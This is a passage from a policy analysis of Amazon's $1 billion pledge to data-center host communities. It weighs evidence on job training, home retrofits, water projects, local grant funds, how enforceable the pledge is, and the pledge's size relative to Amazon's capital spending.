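*Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire and colleagues, 2010) reports the trial most relevant to Amazon's short courses. One of the three programs in the trial, run by an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, offered courses of two to eight weeks to prepare people for jobs in construction, manufacturing and health care. Over two years, people randomly offered a place earned 24% more than the control group, a gain of about $6,300. So a course as short as Amazon's pre-apprenticeship can raise earnings, at least when the organization running it has close ties to unions and knows which jobs are open.

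WorkAdvance tested a longer and more intensive model with four organizations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma. They screened applicants, trained them for a particular industry, helped them find a job and kept coaching them afterward. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra et al., 2016) found that participants earned 14% more on average in the second year than the control group. The gain was 26% at Per Scholas, which trained people in the Bronx as IT technicians for about 15 weeks, but there was little or no gain at another New York organization, which trained people for environmental cleanup work.

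Project QUEST, in San Antonio, takes longer still. It helps people with tuition and books while they take community college courses, mostly in health care, and has them meet regularly with a counselor. Roder and Elliott (2019) found in *Nine Year Gains* that participants were earning roughly $5,000 a year more than the control group nine years after they entered the study. Few job training programs have shown gains that last so long.

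*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) found that participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid industries and occupations, rather than because more of them had jobs. Across programs, certificates that many employers recognize seemed to be important, as did screening applicants and helping with problems such as child care or transportation. Only about one in five WorkAdvance applicants got through the screening. Applicants were randomly assigned after that stage, so the comparison is fair, but the gains apply to people who had already passed tests and interviews.

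Amazon's courses have some of these features. They offer industry credentials, and the employers who need the workers helped write the curriculum. Amazon has said much less about screening or coaching people once they start work. Graduates would also depend heavily on a single industry. If data center construction slowed, thousands of people with the same new certificate could be looking for work at once.

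WorkAdvance cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant. At that rate, training 100,000 people would cost at least $520 million a year, so Amazon could not offer most of its trainees a similar program on the current budget. Amazon does give some money to Per Scholas, an organization with a strong record. It was one of 16 groups that shared $150,000 in Amazon grants in Montgomery County, Missouri, this October. The largest possible grant was $12,000, about enough to put two people through WorkAdvance.

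## How much would 30,000 home retrofits save?

Nearly everyone who lives near a data center has an electricity bill, but many will never go back to college or train as an electrician. Amazon has promised energy-efficiency upgrades to more than 30,000 homes and more than 300 schools and community buildings. Capelouto reported that the home upgrades are for "data center counties", so a family just across the county line presumably wouldn't qualify.

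Amazon hasn't published a budget, list of measures, eligibility rules, contractor names or timetable for this work. The word "upgrade" could cover a job as small as changing ten light bulbs. Shilov (2026), in *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*, calls the work "retrofits", which suggests something more substantial, like insulation or a new heat pump. None of Amazon's local updates from October and November describes a home retrofit under Built Together.

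The income limit, if there is one, will affect how much Amazon's money adds. The federal Weatherization Assistance Program already gives free retrofits to households that earn up to twice the poverty line, or about $66,000 for a family of four. Unlike the Pell Grant, it doesn't reach everyone who qualifies. It pays for roughly 32,000 homes a year, while tens of millions of households are eligible, so most of the homes Amazon paid to retrofit would not have been retrofitted otherwise. Families above the limit get less help than they used to, because Congress ended the main federal tax credit for home efficiency work after 2025. Additionality is therefore probably higher for the retrofits than for the college aid in Virginia.

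### How a retrofit lowers a bill

A full retrofit starts with an energy audit. The auditor fits a powerful fan into an outside door and blows air out of the house, which pulls outdoor air in through every gap. They can then measure how leaky the house is and find the worst leaks with smoke or an infrared camera. The auditor also inspects the insulation, ducts and heating system, and should check that gas appliances vent safely, because sealing a house can trap carbon monoxide inside.

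Workers seal the gaps next, before they insulate, because insulation would cover the gaps without closing them. Many of the important gaps are in the attic floor, around pipes, wires and chimneys, where rising warm air escapes in winter.

Insulation's R-value measures how well it slows the heat passing through a surface. The hourly heat loss in British thermal units (BTU) is the area in square feet times the temperature difference in degrees Fahrenheit, divided by the R-value. When it is 70 degrees indoors and 30 in the attic, a house with a 1,000-square-foot attic floor and old R-11 insulation loses about 3,640 BTU an hour through that floor. Raising the insulation to R-30 cuts the loss to about 1,330, and raising it to R-49 cuts it to about 820. The first 19 points of added R-value save more than four times as much heat as the next 19, so a poorly insulated house gains far more from a retrofit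 than one that already meets a modern building code.

New heating and cooling equipment can save the most, but it also costs the most. A heat pump moves heat from outdoors instead of generating it, and typically delivers two to four units of heat for each unit of electricity. In a home with electric baseboard heaters, it could cut the electricity used for heating by half or more. In a home with a gas furnace, it would lower the gas bill and raise the electricity bill.

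More efficient equipment doesn't always reduce consumption. In *Cash for Coolers*, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) studied a Mexican program that helped 1.9 million households replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut households' electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted. Households that got new air conditioners used more electricity, presumably because the new units were cheaper to run and more pleasant to use. The extra cooling benefits people whose homes were too hot, but it doesn't lower their bills.

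### What 30,000 retrofits would cost

The Weatherization Assistance Program is the best guide to the price of a full retrofit. The Department of Energy, which runs it, capped states' average spending at about $8,500 per home in 2024. According to the department, the average household saves at least $372 a year.

At those averages, retrofitting 30,000 homes would cost $255 million and save their occupants about $11.2 million a year. The savings would take almost 23 years to equal the cost. Energy prices have risen since researchers measured the $372 saving, so it may now be higher. If each home saved $500 a year, the payback time would be 17 years. Insulation can last that long, but a furnace or heat pump may not.

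Amazon could spend much less and still meet its target. In the table, the figures for the two cheaper packages are rough assumptions.

| Work on each home | Cost per home | Cost for 30,000 homes | Saving per home per year | Total saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED bulbs, smart thermostat and weatherstripping | $500 | $15 million | $75 | $2.3 million | 7 years |
| Air sealing and attic insulation | $3,000 | $90 million | $200 | $6 million | 15 years |
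| Full weatherization, at federal averages | $8,500 | $255 million | $372 | $11.2 million | 23 years |

The full version costs 17 times as much as the light one, yet Amazon could report 30,000 upgraded homes either way. The full version would use about a quarter of the $1 billion, a large but feasible share. Adding a $15,000 heat pump to every home would cost another $450 million and leave less than $300 million for everything else in Built Together.

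The light package has the fastest payback, but payback time doesn't matter to a household that gets its retrofit for free. That household is better off saving $372 a year than $75. Many households can also afford their own light bulbs, whereas few low-income families can find $8,500 for insulation. The fairest choice for Amazon might be the middle package in most homes and the full package in the leakiest.

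Instead of spending $8,500 on a retrofit, Amazon could take $100 a month off a family's electricity bill for seven years. A family behind on its bills might well prefer that. The retrofit makes more sense if it lasts for decades, or if the family also values a warmer, less drafty house.

### The Michigan trial

The most rigorous study of the federal program is less encouraging than the $372 figure. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) followed about 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify for free weatherization. It randomly assigned roughly a quarter of them to an intensive recruitment campaign, with home visits, repeated phone calls and help with paperwork.

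Although the work was free and worth around $5,000, only about 6% of the households the campaign tried to recruit got their homes weatherized, compared with about 1% of the others. Recruitment cost more than $1,000 for each additional home weatherized. In an earlier paper on the low take-up, the researchers had suggested that applying, preparing the house and letting workers in is a bigger burden than economists had assumed.

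Because the researchers chose whom to recruit at random, the recruited group should resemble the households they didn't recruit, except for its additional retrofits. If five more homes in every hundred were weatherized and the group's average energy use fell by 1%, the retrofits must have cut energy use in those five homes by about 20%.

The retrofits cut energy use by between 10% and 20%. Engineers' models had predicted more than three times the savings that appeared on the bills, and the retrofits cost about twice as much as the energy they saved. Weatherized homes weren't noticeably warmer, so the families don't seem to have spent the savings on extra heat. Even with the benefit of lower emissions included, the investments had a return of about -7.8% a year.

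If Amazon's retrofits did only as well as Michigan's, $255 million of work would save households roughly $130 million over the retrofits' lifetime. If 6% of households accepted the offer, Amazon would have to approach 500,000 households to complete 30,000 retrofits.

The Department of Energy reasonably objected that the trial covered part of one state during the stimulus that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when the program was expanding very quickly. Federal wage rules also raised labor costs in those years, and some of the money went to repairs and safety work that were never meant to save energy.

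*Weatherization Works* (Tonn et al., 2014), Oak Ridge National Laboratory's national evaluation, estimated a better return, with efficiency measures installed in 2008 saving about $1.40 worth of energy for every dollar spent. It also put the health and household benefits at around $14,000 per home, including fewer asthma attacks and fewer deaths from heat and cold. The energy estimate is based on bills from across the country, an advantage over a study of one state, but the evaluators couldn't assign retrofits at random. The health estimate is less reliable because much of it depends on residents' survey answers about their health and on the dollar value the evaluators gave to a small number of avoided deaths.

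Amazon should expect savings closer to Michigan's than to an engineer's forecast. Other studies have also found that forecasts are too high. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) found that Wisconsin households saved 58% of the predicted amount.

In *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen and colleagues (2023) used records from Illinois homes to look for the causes of the shortfall. Errors in the engineering models explained up to 41% of it, mostly because the models overestimated the savings from wall insulation. Differences in the quality of the work explained up to 43%. Only about 6% came from people using more energy once their homes became cheaper to heat.

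Amazon could address those causes fairly easily. It could inspect finished homes, pay contractors according to how well they seal a house, and choose homes based on what similar retrofits have actually saved. *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy* (Christensen et al., 2024) estimates that choosing homes this way would raise the benefits of the Illinois program from $0.93 to $1.23 for each dollar spent. If more people apply than Amazon can help, it could also choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' bills with the other applicants'. This would cost almost nothing and show whether the program worked.

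Amazon might recruit people more easily than the Michigan researchers did. It could skip the income test, which would remove much of the paperwork, and rely on local groups that residents already know. But residents who have fought a data center may not want its owner's contractors in their homes.

### How many homes is 30,000?

The target of 30,000 homes over five years is about the number the federal weatherization program reaches nationwide in one year. That is a lot for a single company, but some of the counties where Amazon has data centers are very populous. The table compares the target with approximate household numbers, based on Census data.

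| Host community | Households | 30,000 homes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Umatilla and Morrow counties, Oregon | 32,000 | 94% |
| St. Joseph County, Indiana | 105,000 | 29% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 145,000 | 21% |
| Prince William County, Virginia | 155,000 | 19% |
| Franklin County, Ohio | 540,000 | 6% |
| All of these combined | 977,000 | 3% |

With 30,000 retrofits, Amazon could cover nearly every home in its part of eastern Oregon, or about one in 33 across all six counties in the table. The actual share would be lower because Amazon also has data centers in many other counties. If the retrofits saved $11.2 million a year, the average would be about $11 per household across the six counties, but most households would save nothing and a few would save several hundred dollars.

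Dividing the retrofits evenly among counties would waste money. Loudoun's population has grown about fivefold since 1990, so most of its homes are fairly new and probably have decent insulation. Retrofitting older houses in poorer counties would usually save more. Those houses are also more likely to have leaking roofs or unsafe wiring, which often have to be repaired before the federal program's contractors can start. Paying for those repairs would be a good use of Amazon's money, because homes the government has turned away could then qualify for federal retrofits.

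Renters complicate the choice further because the landlord has to agree to the work, but the tenant usually gets the lower bill. The landlord could also raise the rent later because the home is more comfortable. The federal program restricts such increases, and Amazon would need a similar rule if it wanted tenants to keep the benefit.

### Lower bills at the same electricity rates

A retrofit reduces the amount of electricity a household buys, but not the price per kilowatt-hour. Suppose two neighbors each use 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month at 17 cents, so each pays $170. One gets a retrofit that cuts electricity use by 10%, which lowers the bill to $153. If the rate then rises to 18.9 cents, the neighbor with the retrofit pays $170 again, which is $19 less than without it, and the other pays $189.

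In principle, efficiency can even push rates up slightly. Utilities pay for poles, wires and power plants no matter how much electricity they sell, so if they sell less, each kilowatt-hour must cover more of that cost. With 30,000 homes spread across many utilities, the effect would be too small to notice.

The benefit to the grid depends on when the homes save electricity. A utility has to build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, when homes use the most and data centers are running too. A well-insulated house needs less cooling or heating at those times. If each retrofit cut peak demand by one kilowatt, a generous assumption for homes heated with gas, 30,000 retrofits would free up 30 megawatts. Amazon's agreement with Northern Indiana Public Service Company allows for up to 3 gigawatts of new capacity, 100 times as much.

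At $8,500 a home, that would work out at $8,500 per kilowatt of peak demand, whereas a new gas power plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt. The retrofit needs no fuel, but full weatherization is still an expensive way to free up capacity for data centers. Replacing electric baseboard heaters with heat pumps would free up much more per home in winter. The nonprofit Rewiring America argued in *Homegrown Energy* (2025) that technology companies should pay for home upgrades like these to meet their own need for power. Replacing gas furnaces with heat pumps would instead add to demand on cold mornings when some grids are already short of supply.

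Amazon's work in Indiana shows how much more a change in rates can do. Amazon is giving $2.5 million for energy assistance and efficiency programs for low-income customers of Indiana Michigan Power. The money goes through the Indiana Community Action Association, which is sensible because its member agencies already help families with bills and weatherization, and know how to check incomes and hire contractors. But at $8,500 per full retrofit, the entire $2.5 million would pay for only about 290 homes. Retrofitting 30,000 homes would cost about 100 times as much.

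Indiana Michigan Power also announced a 3.6% cut in residential bills in May and another 5% in August. Amazon says revenue from large users such as data centers was part of the reason. On a $150 monthly bill, the two cuts together save about $150 a year, and customers don't have to apply or have work done on their homes. If only a fifth of that, $30 a year, came from large users, the saving across roughly 400,000 homes in the utility's Indiana territory would be $12 million a year, slightly more than the total from 30,000 full retrofits. Critics dispute whether data centers lower rates or raise them, but the effect of a small change in either direction could easily exceed the savings from the retrofits.

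### Schools and community buildings

The promise to upgrade 300 schools and community buildings is even harder to price. New lighting for a small library might cost $50,000, while replacing the heating and cooling system in a large school can cost several million dollars. The total could be $15 million if every project cost as little as the library's, or $600 million if the average cost were $2 million.

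Schools need the money. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office estimated that 41% of school districts needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and cooling systems in at least half of their schools. Better ventilation and cooling can also help children concentrate, which may be a larger benefit than the energy savings.

A recent Amazon grant in Louisa County, Virginia, gives some idea of how much a community building could save, though Amazon didn't describe it as part of Built Together. The grant paid for rooftop solar panels at the Louisa County Resource Council, a charity that gives food and other help to nearly 4,000 people a month. Its 15,000-square-foot building has more than a dozen refrigerators and freezers. Amazon says the panels should save about $1,000 a month, and the charity estimates that the savings could provide nearly 48,000 meals a year.

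That estimate is 25 cents a meal, so it must depend heavily on donated or very cheap food. The $12,000 annual saving is more reliable. If all 300 buildings saved as much, the total would be $3.6 million a year. But a food pantry with a dozen freezers is an unusually good candidate, and a church hall that opens twice a week would save much less.

### The water projects

Built Together also includes water conservation, but Amazon has given no target for it comparable to the 30,000 homes. TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026) lists "water and energy preservation" among the fund's purposes.

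Amazon was already spending heavily on water. In September Amazon (2026) announced $400 million for water projects in eastern Oregon, which it says will expand public water systems and replenish nearly four times as much water as its data centers there use. The new wastewater recycling system in Spotsylvania County, Virginia, will cost $480 million and includes more than 20 miles of pipeline. The county will own the system and can sell the recycled water to other businesses. Amazon doesn't give its share of the cost, but says residents aren't paying for the system through their water bills.

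Together, these two projects cost $880 million. If Built Together included projects of this size, it could reach $1 billion with very little new spending on homes or colleges. The Spotsylvania system also supplies cooling water that Amazon needs, so at least part of its cost is an ordinary business expense.

Most of Amazon's other water projects fund replenishment, which is work that saves or restores water to make up for what its data centers consume. Amazon aims by 2030 to return more water to communities than it uses, and was 75% of the way there in June, according to Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026).

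In Wharton County, Texas, where Amazon plans a 13-building campus, the company is paying to help farmers let their fields dry out between floodings instead of keeping them under water. Amazon expects this to save more than 225 million gallons a year for ten years. The buildings won't use water for cooling and should use about 16,000 gallons of drinking-quality water a day, or 5.8 million a year. The farm project would save nearly 40 times that amount.

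In Somervell County, Amazon is putting about $3.75 million into a project that it expects to return more than 330 million gallons a year to the Brazos River basin, about as much as 70 average Amazon data centers use. If the project lasts ten years, the water will cost little more than $1 per thousand gallons, much less than most households pay for tap water. At that price, even a small part of Built Together could replenish a lot of water.

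Water saved in one place doesn't always make up for water used in another. A farmer who takes less from a river helps others who draw on that river, but not a family whose well depends on a separate aquifer. In eastern Oregon, many private wells contain unsafe levels of nitrate, mostly from farming. Returning more water to the area wouldn't by itself make those wells safe to drink from.

Residents also need to know how much water Amazon uses locally before they can judge what it returns. In late September Amazon was spending $20 million on conservation along the Colorado River but still wouldn't disclose its water use, according to *Amazon is spending $20 million to support water conservation* (Amir, 2026). Three days later Amazon promised to publish its water use every year. Those reports will be much more useful if they give a figure for each site, because a national total would show little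 about the effect on any one river or aquifer.

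## Who decides on local spending, and can the pledge be enforced?

The rest of Built Together is flexible yearly funding for local needs, from fire equipment to affordable housing. Garman says Amazon will work with county officials and "trusted community organizations" to find the best uses. He describes this as "providing resources and letting communities decide," a line Osmonbekov quotes.

A county may well get to choose between a fire engine and a playground, but Amazon decides which counties host its data centers, how much each one gets, which organizations it trusts and when to stop. In Warren County, Mississippi, Amazon committed $150,000 to a community fund and later raised the amount to nearly $250,000. Because Amazon can change the amount on its own, it could also lower it.

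County officials can reasonably represent residents, who elect them. But they also help decide whether Amazon can build, so the officials and the company each have a reason to please the other. Amazon gave residents a more direct say at a recent community day in eastern Oregon, where it drew five names and let each winner choose a local nonprofit to receive $2,000.

### How Amazon's county funds choose recipients

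Amazon already has small grant funds in many host communities. The one in Montgomery County, Missouri, gave grants this October to the training organization Per Scholas and 15 other groups. The largest grant went to a food pantry in Hermann. Others paid for a school robotics program, a diaper program for young families and improvements to a ballpark.

ChangeX, a nonprofit based in Dublin, runs the fund and selects the recipients. According to ChangeX's *Amazon Montgomery County Missouri Community Fund*, applicants could choose from a list of ready-made projects, such as a tiny neighborhood food pantry or an introductory AI lesson, and get money on a first-come, first-served basis. They could also propose their own project, which ChangeX's staff would compare with the others. Every project had to fit one of the fund's themes, which include hunger, education, the environment and support for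 veterans.

Applications to fund people's own projects closed on 24 July, ten weeks before Amazon announced Built Together. The October grants are therefore a good guide to how Amazon gives money locally, but they aren't evidence of new spending.

Recipients usually get 70% of the money at the start and the rest after they report on the results, with photos. Under ChangeX's *Applicant terms & conditions*, ChangeX checks receipts and can demand money back if a group spends it on anything other than its project. Disputes go to the Irish courts, which would be inconvenient for American recipients. The terms also state that AWS expects no favorable treatment in return for its funding.

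In Virginia's Rappahannock region, Amazon takes part in choosing grant recipients. A committee at the local Community Foundation recommends recipients and Amazon then reviews the list, according to GrantExec's *The Amazon Rappahannock Region Community Fund*. Fredericksburg Chamber's *Amazon and The Community Foundation launch $300,000 grant fund* also describes a review by both organizations. This year's round offers $350,000 across five counties, according to Fredericksburg Chamber's *Amazon Rappahannock Region Community Fund Announces $350,000 in Grants*. A local foundation probably knows the applicants better than ChangeX does, but a group that has criticized data centers might hesitate to apply if Amazon reviews the list.

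The table shows six of Amazon's other funds, using its own figures.

| Fund | Total awarded | Groups or projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Missouri | $150,000 | 16 | $9,400 |
| Richmond County, North Carolina | $200,000 | 28 | $7,100 |
| Warren County, Mississippi | Nearly $250,000 | 28 | $8,900 |
| Luzerne and Columbia counties, Pennsylvania | $250,000 | 28 | $8,900 |
| Newton, Butts and Douglas counties, Georgia | $400,000 | 41 | $9,800 |
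| Gilroy and Hayward, California | $200,000 | 28 | $7,100 |

Grants of this size can help a small charity substantially. One grant in Richmond County is helping to provide beds for 200 children. But all six funds together awarded about $1.45 million, slightly less than Amazon separately gave the fire department in Hamlet, a small city in the same county.

### The larger local gifts

Hamlet's $1.5 million pays for a new fire substation, two trucks, equipment, and the first two years of staffing. The fire chief expects crews to arrive six to seven minutes sooner in the area the substation will serve, and expects homeowners there to save $300 to $500 a year on insurance. The substation may be worth more to residents than dozens of small grants. From the third year, the city will have to pay the three full-time firefighters it is adding, though taxes from the data center may well cover their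 salaries.

In Montgomery County, Amazon is contributing more than $7 million alongside its $10 billion campus. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* lists $3 million for emergency dispatch, more than $1 million for a gathering space at the fairgrounds and $3 million for community programs. Local groups could openly apply only for the $150,000 fund, which is about 2% of the total. Amazon presumably settled most of the rest with officials and organizations it already knew.

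Built Together's flexible money would have to be closer in size to these larger gifts to pay for roads or housing. If Amazon set aside $200 million of the $1 billion as flexible money and divided it equally among 40 counties, each would get $1 million a year for five years. That is enough each year for about one new fire engine or perhaps three affordable apartments. It would make a noticeable difference in a small rural county, but Loudoun County, with more than 400,000 people, would get less than $2.50 per resident each year.

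### How anyone could check

Garman promises "transparent reporting on outcomes". An outcome is a change in people's lives, such as a fire crew arriving sooner. Companies more often report activity, because it is easier to count. In a 2025 report on its home region around Seattle, Amazon cites 180,000 hours of free computer science and other STEM education, a figure that doesn't show how much the students learned. In Hamlet, the fire department could measure an outcome by comparing response times before and after the substation opens.

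Tracking the money requires a list of counties, a yearly schedule of payments and a baseline for Amazon's earlier spending. An outside auditor would make the figures more credible. The baseline is especially important because CBS News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns* (2026) describes the pledge as an addition to existing commitments. Without a baseline, nobody outside Amazon could tell whether Built Together adds to or replaces the company's earlier spending of roughly $330 million a year.

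*Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small independent tracker of corporate statements, lists public records that could test several of Amazon's promises. For example, a county NDA dated after 2 October would show that Amazon had broken its promise on secrecy, and air permits will show what kind of backup generators it installs. The page lists no such record for the $1 billion pledge, which it marks as due in October 2031.

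Companies generally don't have to disclose their direct gifts, but counties, public colleges and fire departments usually have to disclose what they receive. A patient researcher could add up much of the spending from those records. Gifts to private charities would be harder to trace.

Amazon would clearly break the pledge if it failed to reach the $1 billion total by October 2031. A breach would be less clear if the total included loans, grants Amazon had already planned, or pipes that its own data centers needed. Amazon should therefore publish what qualifies before it starts counting.

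### Three kinds of promise

If a company promises a county $2 million for its fire department, pays half and then stops, the county's options depend on the legal form of the promise.

| Legal form | Who signs | Who can sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Only the company, if anyone | Usually nobody, unless a particular recipient relied on the promise | Bad publicity |
| Condition in a zoning or tax agreement | The company and the local government | The local government | Withheld permits, loss of the tax break, repayment or a court order |
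| Community benefits agreement | The developer and community groups, sometimes with the local government | Whoever signed | A court order or damages, sometimes through arbitration |

A voluntary pledge is hard to enforce because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and a county that receives such a pledge gives nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce charitable pledges, especially if the recipient reasonably relied on the money, for instance by ordering a fire engine. But Amazon made the $1 billion pledge to host communities in general, so it would be hard for any one county to claim a particular share. Investors or regulators could act if a company lied about its plans, but that wouldn't get the county the promised money.

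Individual gifts can be easier to enforce than the overall pledge. If Amazon signs a grant agreement with a city or with the foundation behind Virginia's college program, that recipient may be able to sue for unpaid money. More of the $1 billion could become enforceable as Amazon signs more of these agreements.

When a company applies for a rezoning or a tax break, the two sides negotiate before the county grants it, and the agreement lists the payments and their dates. If the company stops paying, the county can refuse the next building permit or end the tax break. It can also recover past tax savings if the agreement includes a clawback, a clause requiring repayment.

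The law limits what a county can demand. The Supreme Court requires permit conditions to have a clear connection to a project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A fire engine for a site full of diesel generators would probably pass that test more easily than scholarships for nurses. A company can agree to more in a negotiated deal, particularly when it wants a tax break that the county is free to refuse.

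Officials in one remote Oregon county voted to give Amazon tax breaks worth an estimated $1 billion for five more data centers, according to AP's *Amazon will get $1 billion in tax breaks in Oregon* (2023). That is about as much as Built Together's entire national budget. Local officials often don't realize how much power they have to attach conditions, according to an interview in Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Activism at the Local Level Can Rein In Corporate Subsidies*.

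In a community benefits agreement, residents' groups usually promise to support a project, or at least not to fight it, and the developer promises specific benefits in return. If the developer stops paying, the groups can sue even if the county would rather avoid a dispute. But they need to still exist and be able to afford a lawyer, perhaps ten years later. Few of these agreements have reached a court, so it isn't certain how judges would treat them. The safest approach is to write the benefits into the county's own agreement with the developer as well, so that either the groups or the county can enforce them.

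### A court-backed agreement in Michigan

Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, has one of the more enforceable data center agreements. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone land where the developer Related Digital planned a $7 billion campus. The developer and the landowners sued, and the board settled within weeks because it worried that it would lose.

The settlement lets the project go ahead and requires about $14 million in local payments: $8 million for fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. It also limits noise and the use of water for cooling. The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. If the developer doesn't pay, the township can go back to court, and the developer can be penalized for contempt.

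Residents who were not part of the case have no right to enforce the settlement. The judge refused a neighbor's request to join the case and challenge it. Many people in the township had wanted the board to keep fighting, so the settlement is a better example of an enforceable agreement than of a community deciding for itself.

The payments were about 0.2% of the project's cost, compared with about 0.07% for Amazon's $7 million in Montgomery County. Two projects are too few to show that bargaining pays better than waiting for a gift, but the difference is useful to a county about to negotiate.

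Amazon's electricity arrangements in Indiana also bind the company. Inside the Suits found that Amazon's guarantee to pay for at least 80% of its expected demand matches the utility's rules for every new customer of that size. Those rules also require a contract of at least 12 years, a fee for large cuts in capacity, and collateral. For community money, a county could similarly ask for a minimum annual payment, a fixed term, and a fee for leaving early.

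Congress came close to writing one of Amazon's other promises into law. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make large data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. On 30 September, two days before Amazon promised to cover such costs, the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate.

### Have companies kept promises like these?

Amazon has kept some large voluntary pledges. In 2021 it promised to hire 100,000 veterans and military spouses within three years, and it says it passed that number in January 2024. It also met a 2021 goal of committing $2 billion to create or preserve 20,000 affordable homes, although much of that money was in loans.

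In 2019 Amazon said it would make half of its shipments carbon neutral by 2030. It dropped that goal in 2023, saying that its broader 2040 climate target made a separate one unnecessary, and nobody could make it keep the earlier promise.

Corporate pledges can include loans and investments as well as gifts. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, America's 50 largest public companies and their foundations pledged nearly $50 billion to address racial inequality. *The Washington Post* found in 2021 that more than 90% of that was loans or investments from which the companies could profit. Amazon often describes Built Together as an investment, so its reports should separate gifts from money it expects to get back.

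Conditions in tax agreements have sometimes protected the public. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory complex that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. Because the state had tied the credits to results, Foxconn received none for the early years, when it missed its hiring targets. In 2021 the two sides reduced the deal to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. Local governments, however, had already spent heavily on land and roads. Microsoft is now building data centers on part of the site.

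The record of community benefits agreements is mixed, and most of the evidence comes from case studies of stadiums and other large urban developments. One of the first agreements, in 2001, covered a sports and entertainment district in Los Angeles. It included affordable housing, local hiring goals and money for parks. In *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* (2015), Saito and Truong found that the developer had largely carried out the agreement.

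A 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, a Brooklyn development with an arena and apartment towers, went much worse. The developer was supposed to pay for an independent monitor but never hired one. A separate agreement with New York State set penalties of $2,000 a month for each affordable apartment that the developer failed to finish by May 2025. The developer was 876 apartments short, which meant penalties of about $1.75 million a month. But the penalties depended on the state's willingness to impose them, and it held off collecting while it negotiated with new developers.

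*The New York Times* reported in 2017 that, of the money paid out by the fund for neighbors of the new Yankee Stadium in the Bronx, only about 30% had gone to groups in the stadium's zip code or the four around it. Listing the eligible counties might not be enough to prevent this under Built Together, because a county can cover hundreds of square miles and the people who hear the generators may live on a few roads.

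A county's bargaining power is greatest before it approves a project. Many of the places eligible for Built Together already have Amazon data centers, so their next good chance to negotiate may come when the company wants to expand. Hamlet could then ask for a contract that covers its three firefighters' salaries after the second year.

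## Is the pledge really 0.1% of Amazon's AI spending?

The 0.1% figure is about right as a comparison of one year of Built Together with one year of Amazon's capital expenditure. It appeared the day after the announcement in the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, Morales (2026), *Amazon promises to spend $1 billion on communities*, which described the "planned spend" as "just 0.1% of its 2026 AI infrastructure investments". The figure is too low for the full $1 billion, which most readers would take "planned spend" to mean because the headline mentions that amount first. If $1 billion were 0.1% of Amazon's spending this year, Amazon would be spending $1 trillion, more than four times the real amount.

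The 0.1% figure is correct only if the $1 billion is spread over five years, at $200 million a year. Amazon originally forecast spending of $200 billion for 2026 and now forecasts $220 billion, so the table shows both.

| Amount | Share of $200 billion | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the pledge ($200 million) | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| The whole pledge ($1 billion) | 0.50% | 0.45% |

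Comparing one year of the pledge with one year of spending is fairer because both amounts cover the same length of time. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and promises a charity $500 over five years is giving 0.2% of their income, not 1%. Comparing the five-year totals gives the same answer. If Amazon kept spending $220 billion a year, it would spend $1.1 trillion over five years, and $1 billion is 0.09% of that.

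It isn't clear who calculated the 0.1% figure. The headline puts it right after "critics push back", which suggests it came from them, but names no critic, and the line below attributes only the word "bribe" to them. The publication may well have done the calculation itself. Some critics made the same point without a number, such as the environmental group Stand.earth, which called the money a "drop in the bucket".

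### What the $220 billion includes

Amazon's capital expenditure covers more than "AI infrastructure". The total also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says most of it is for AI data centers. AWS also uses its data centers for ordinary cloud computing. The $220 billion is a worldwide figure, while Built Together is starting in the United States.

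Counting only American AI data centers would make the pledge look more generous. If they account for three-quarters of the $220 billion, one year of the pledge is 0.12% of the spending on them, and if they account for half, it is 0.18%. The share would reach 0.5% only if Amazon were spending just $40 billion a year on them, which seems far too low for a company building several $10 billion campuses at once.

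Amazon's latest results, published on 29 October, hardly change the answer. Jassy kept the forecast at $220 billion. Amazon (2026) also reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September, $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. That spending was therefore about $211 billion. One year of the pledge is 0.095% of that, so the 0.1% figure is also about right for money Amazon has actually spent.

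The share will probably fall. Amazon expects its capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027, according to 鲍's (2026) account of its investor call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If it rose by 20% a year from 2027 through 2031, Amazon would spend nearly $2 trillion over that period, and the pledge would be 0.05% of the total. But spending could drop if demand for AI is weaker than expected. Amazon's shares fell 7% after the results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using.

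Host communities would get the same $200 million a year in either case. That would have been 0.16% of the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025.

### The $1 billion Amazon had already spent

The 0.1% figure leaves out Amazon's older community spending, which by Garman's account averaged about $333 million a year over the past three years. According to CBS News, the new money is supposed to come on top of "existing commitments", but that doesn't guarantee that the older spending will continue at the same rate. For example, Amazon could honor a three-year grant that ends in 2027 and then not renew it.

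The table shows what host communities would receive each year, depending on what happens to the older spending.

| Older spending | Yearly total with Built Together | Change from before | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in full | $533 million | Up $200 million | 0.24% |
| Falls by half | $367 million | Up $33 million | 0.17% |
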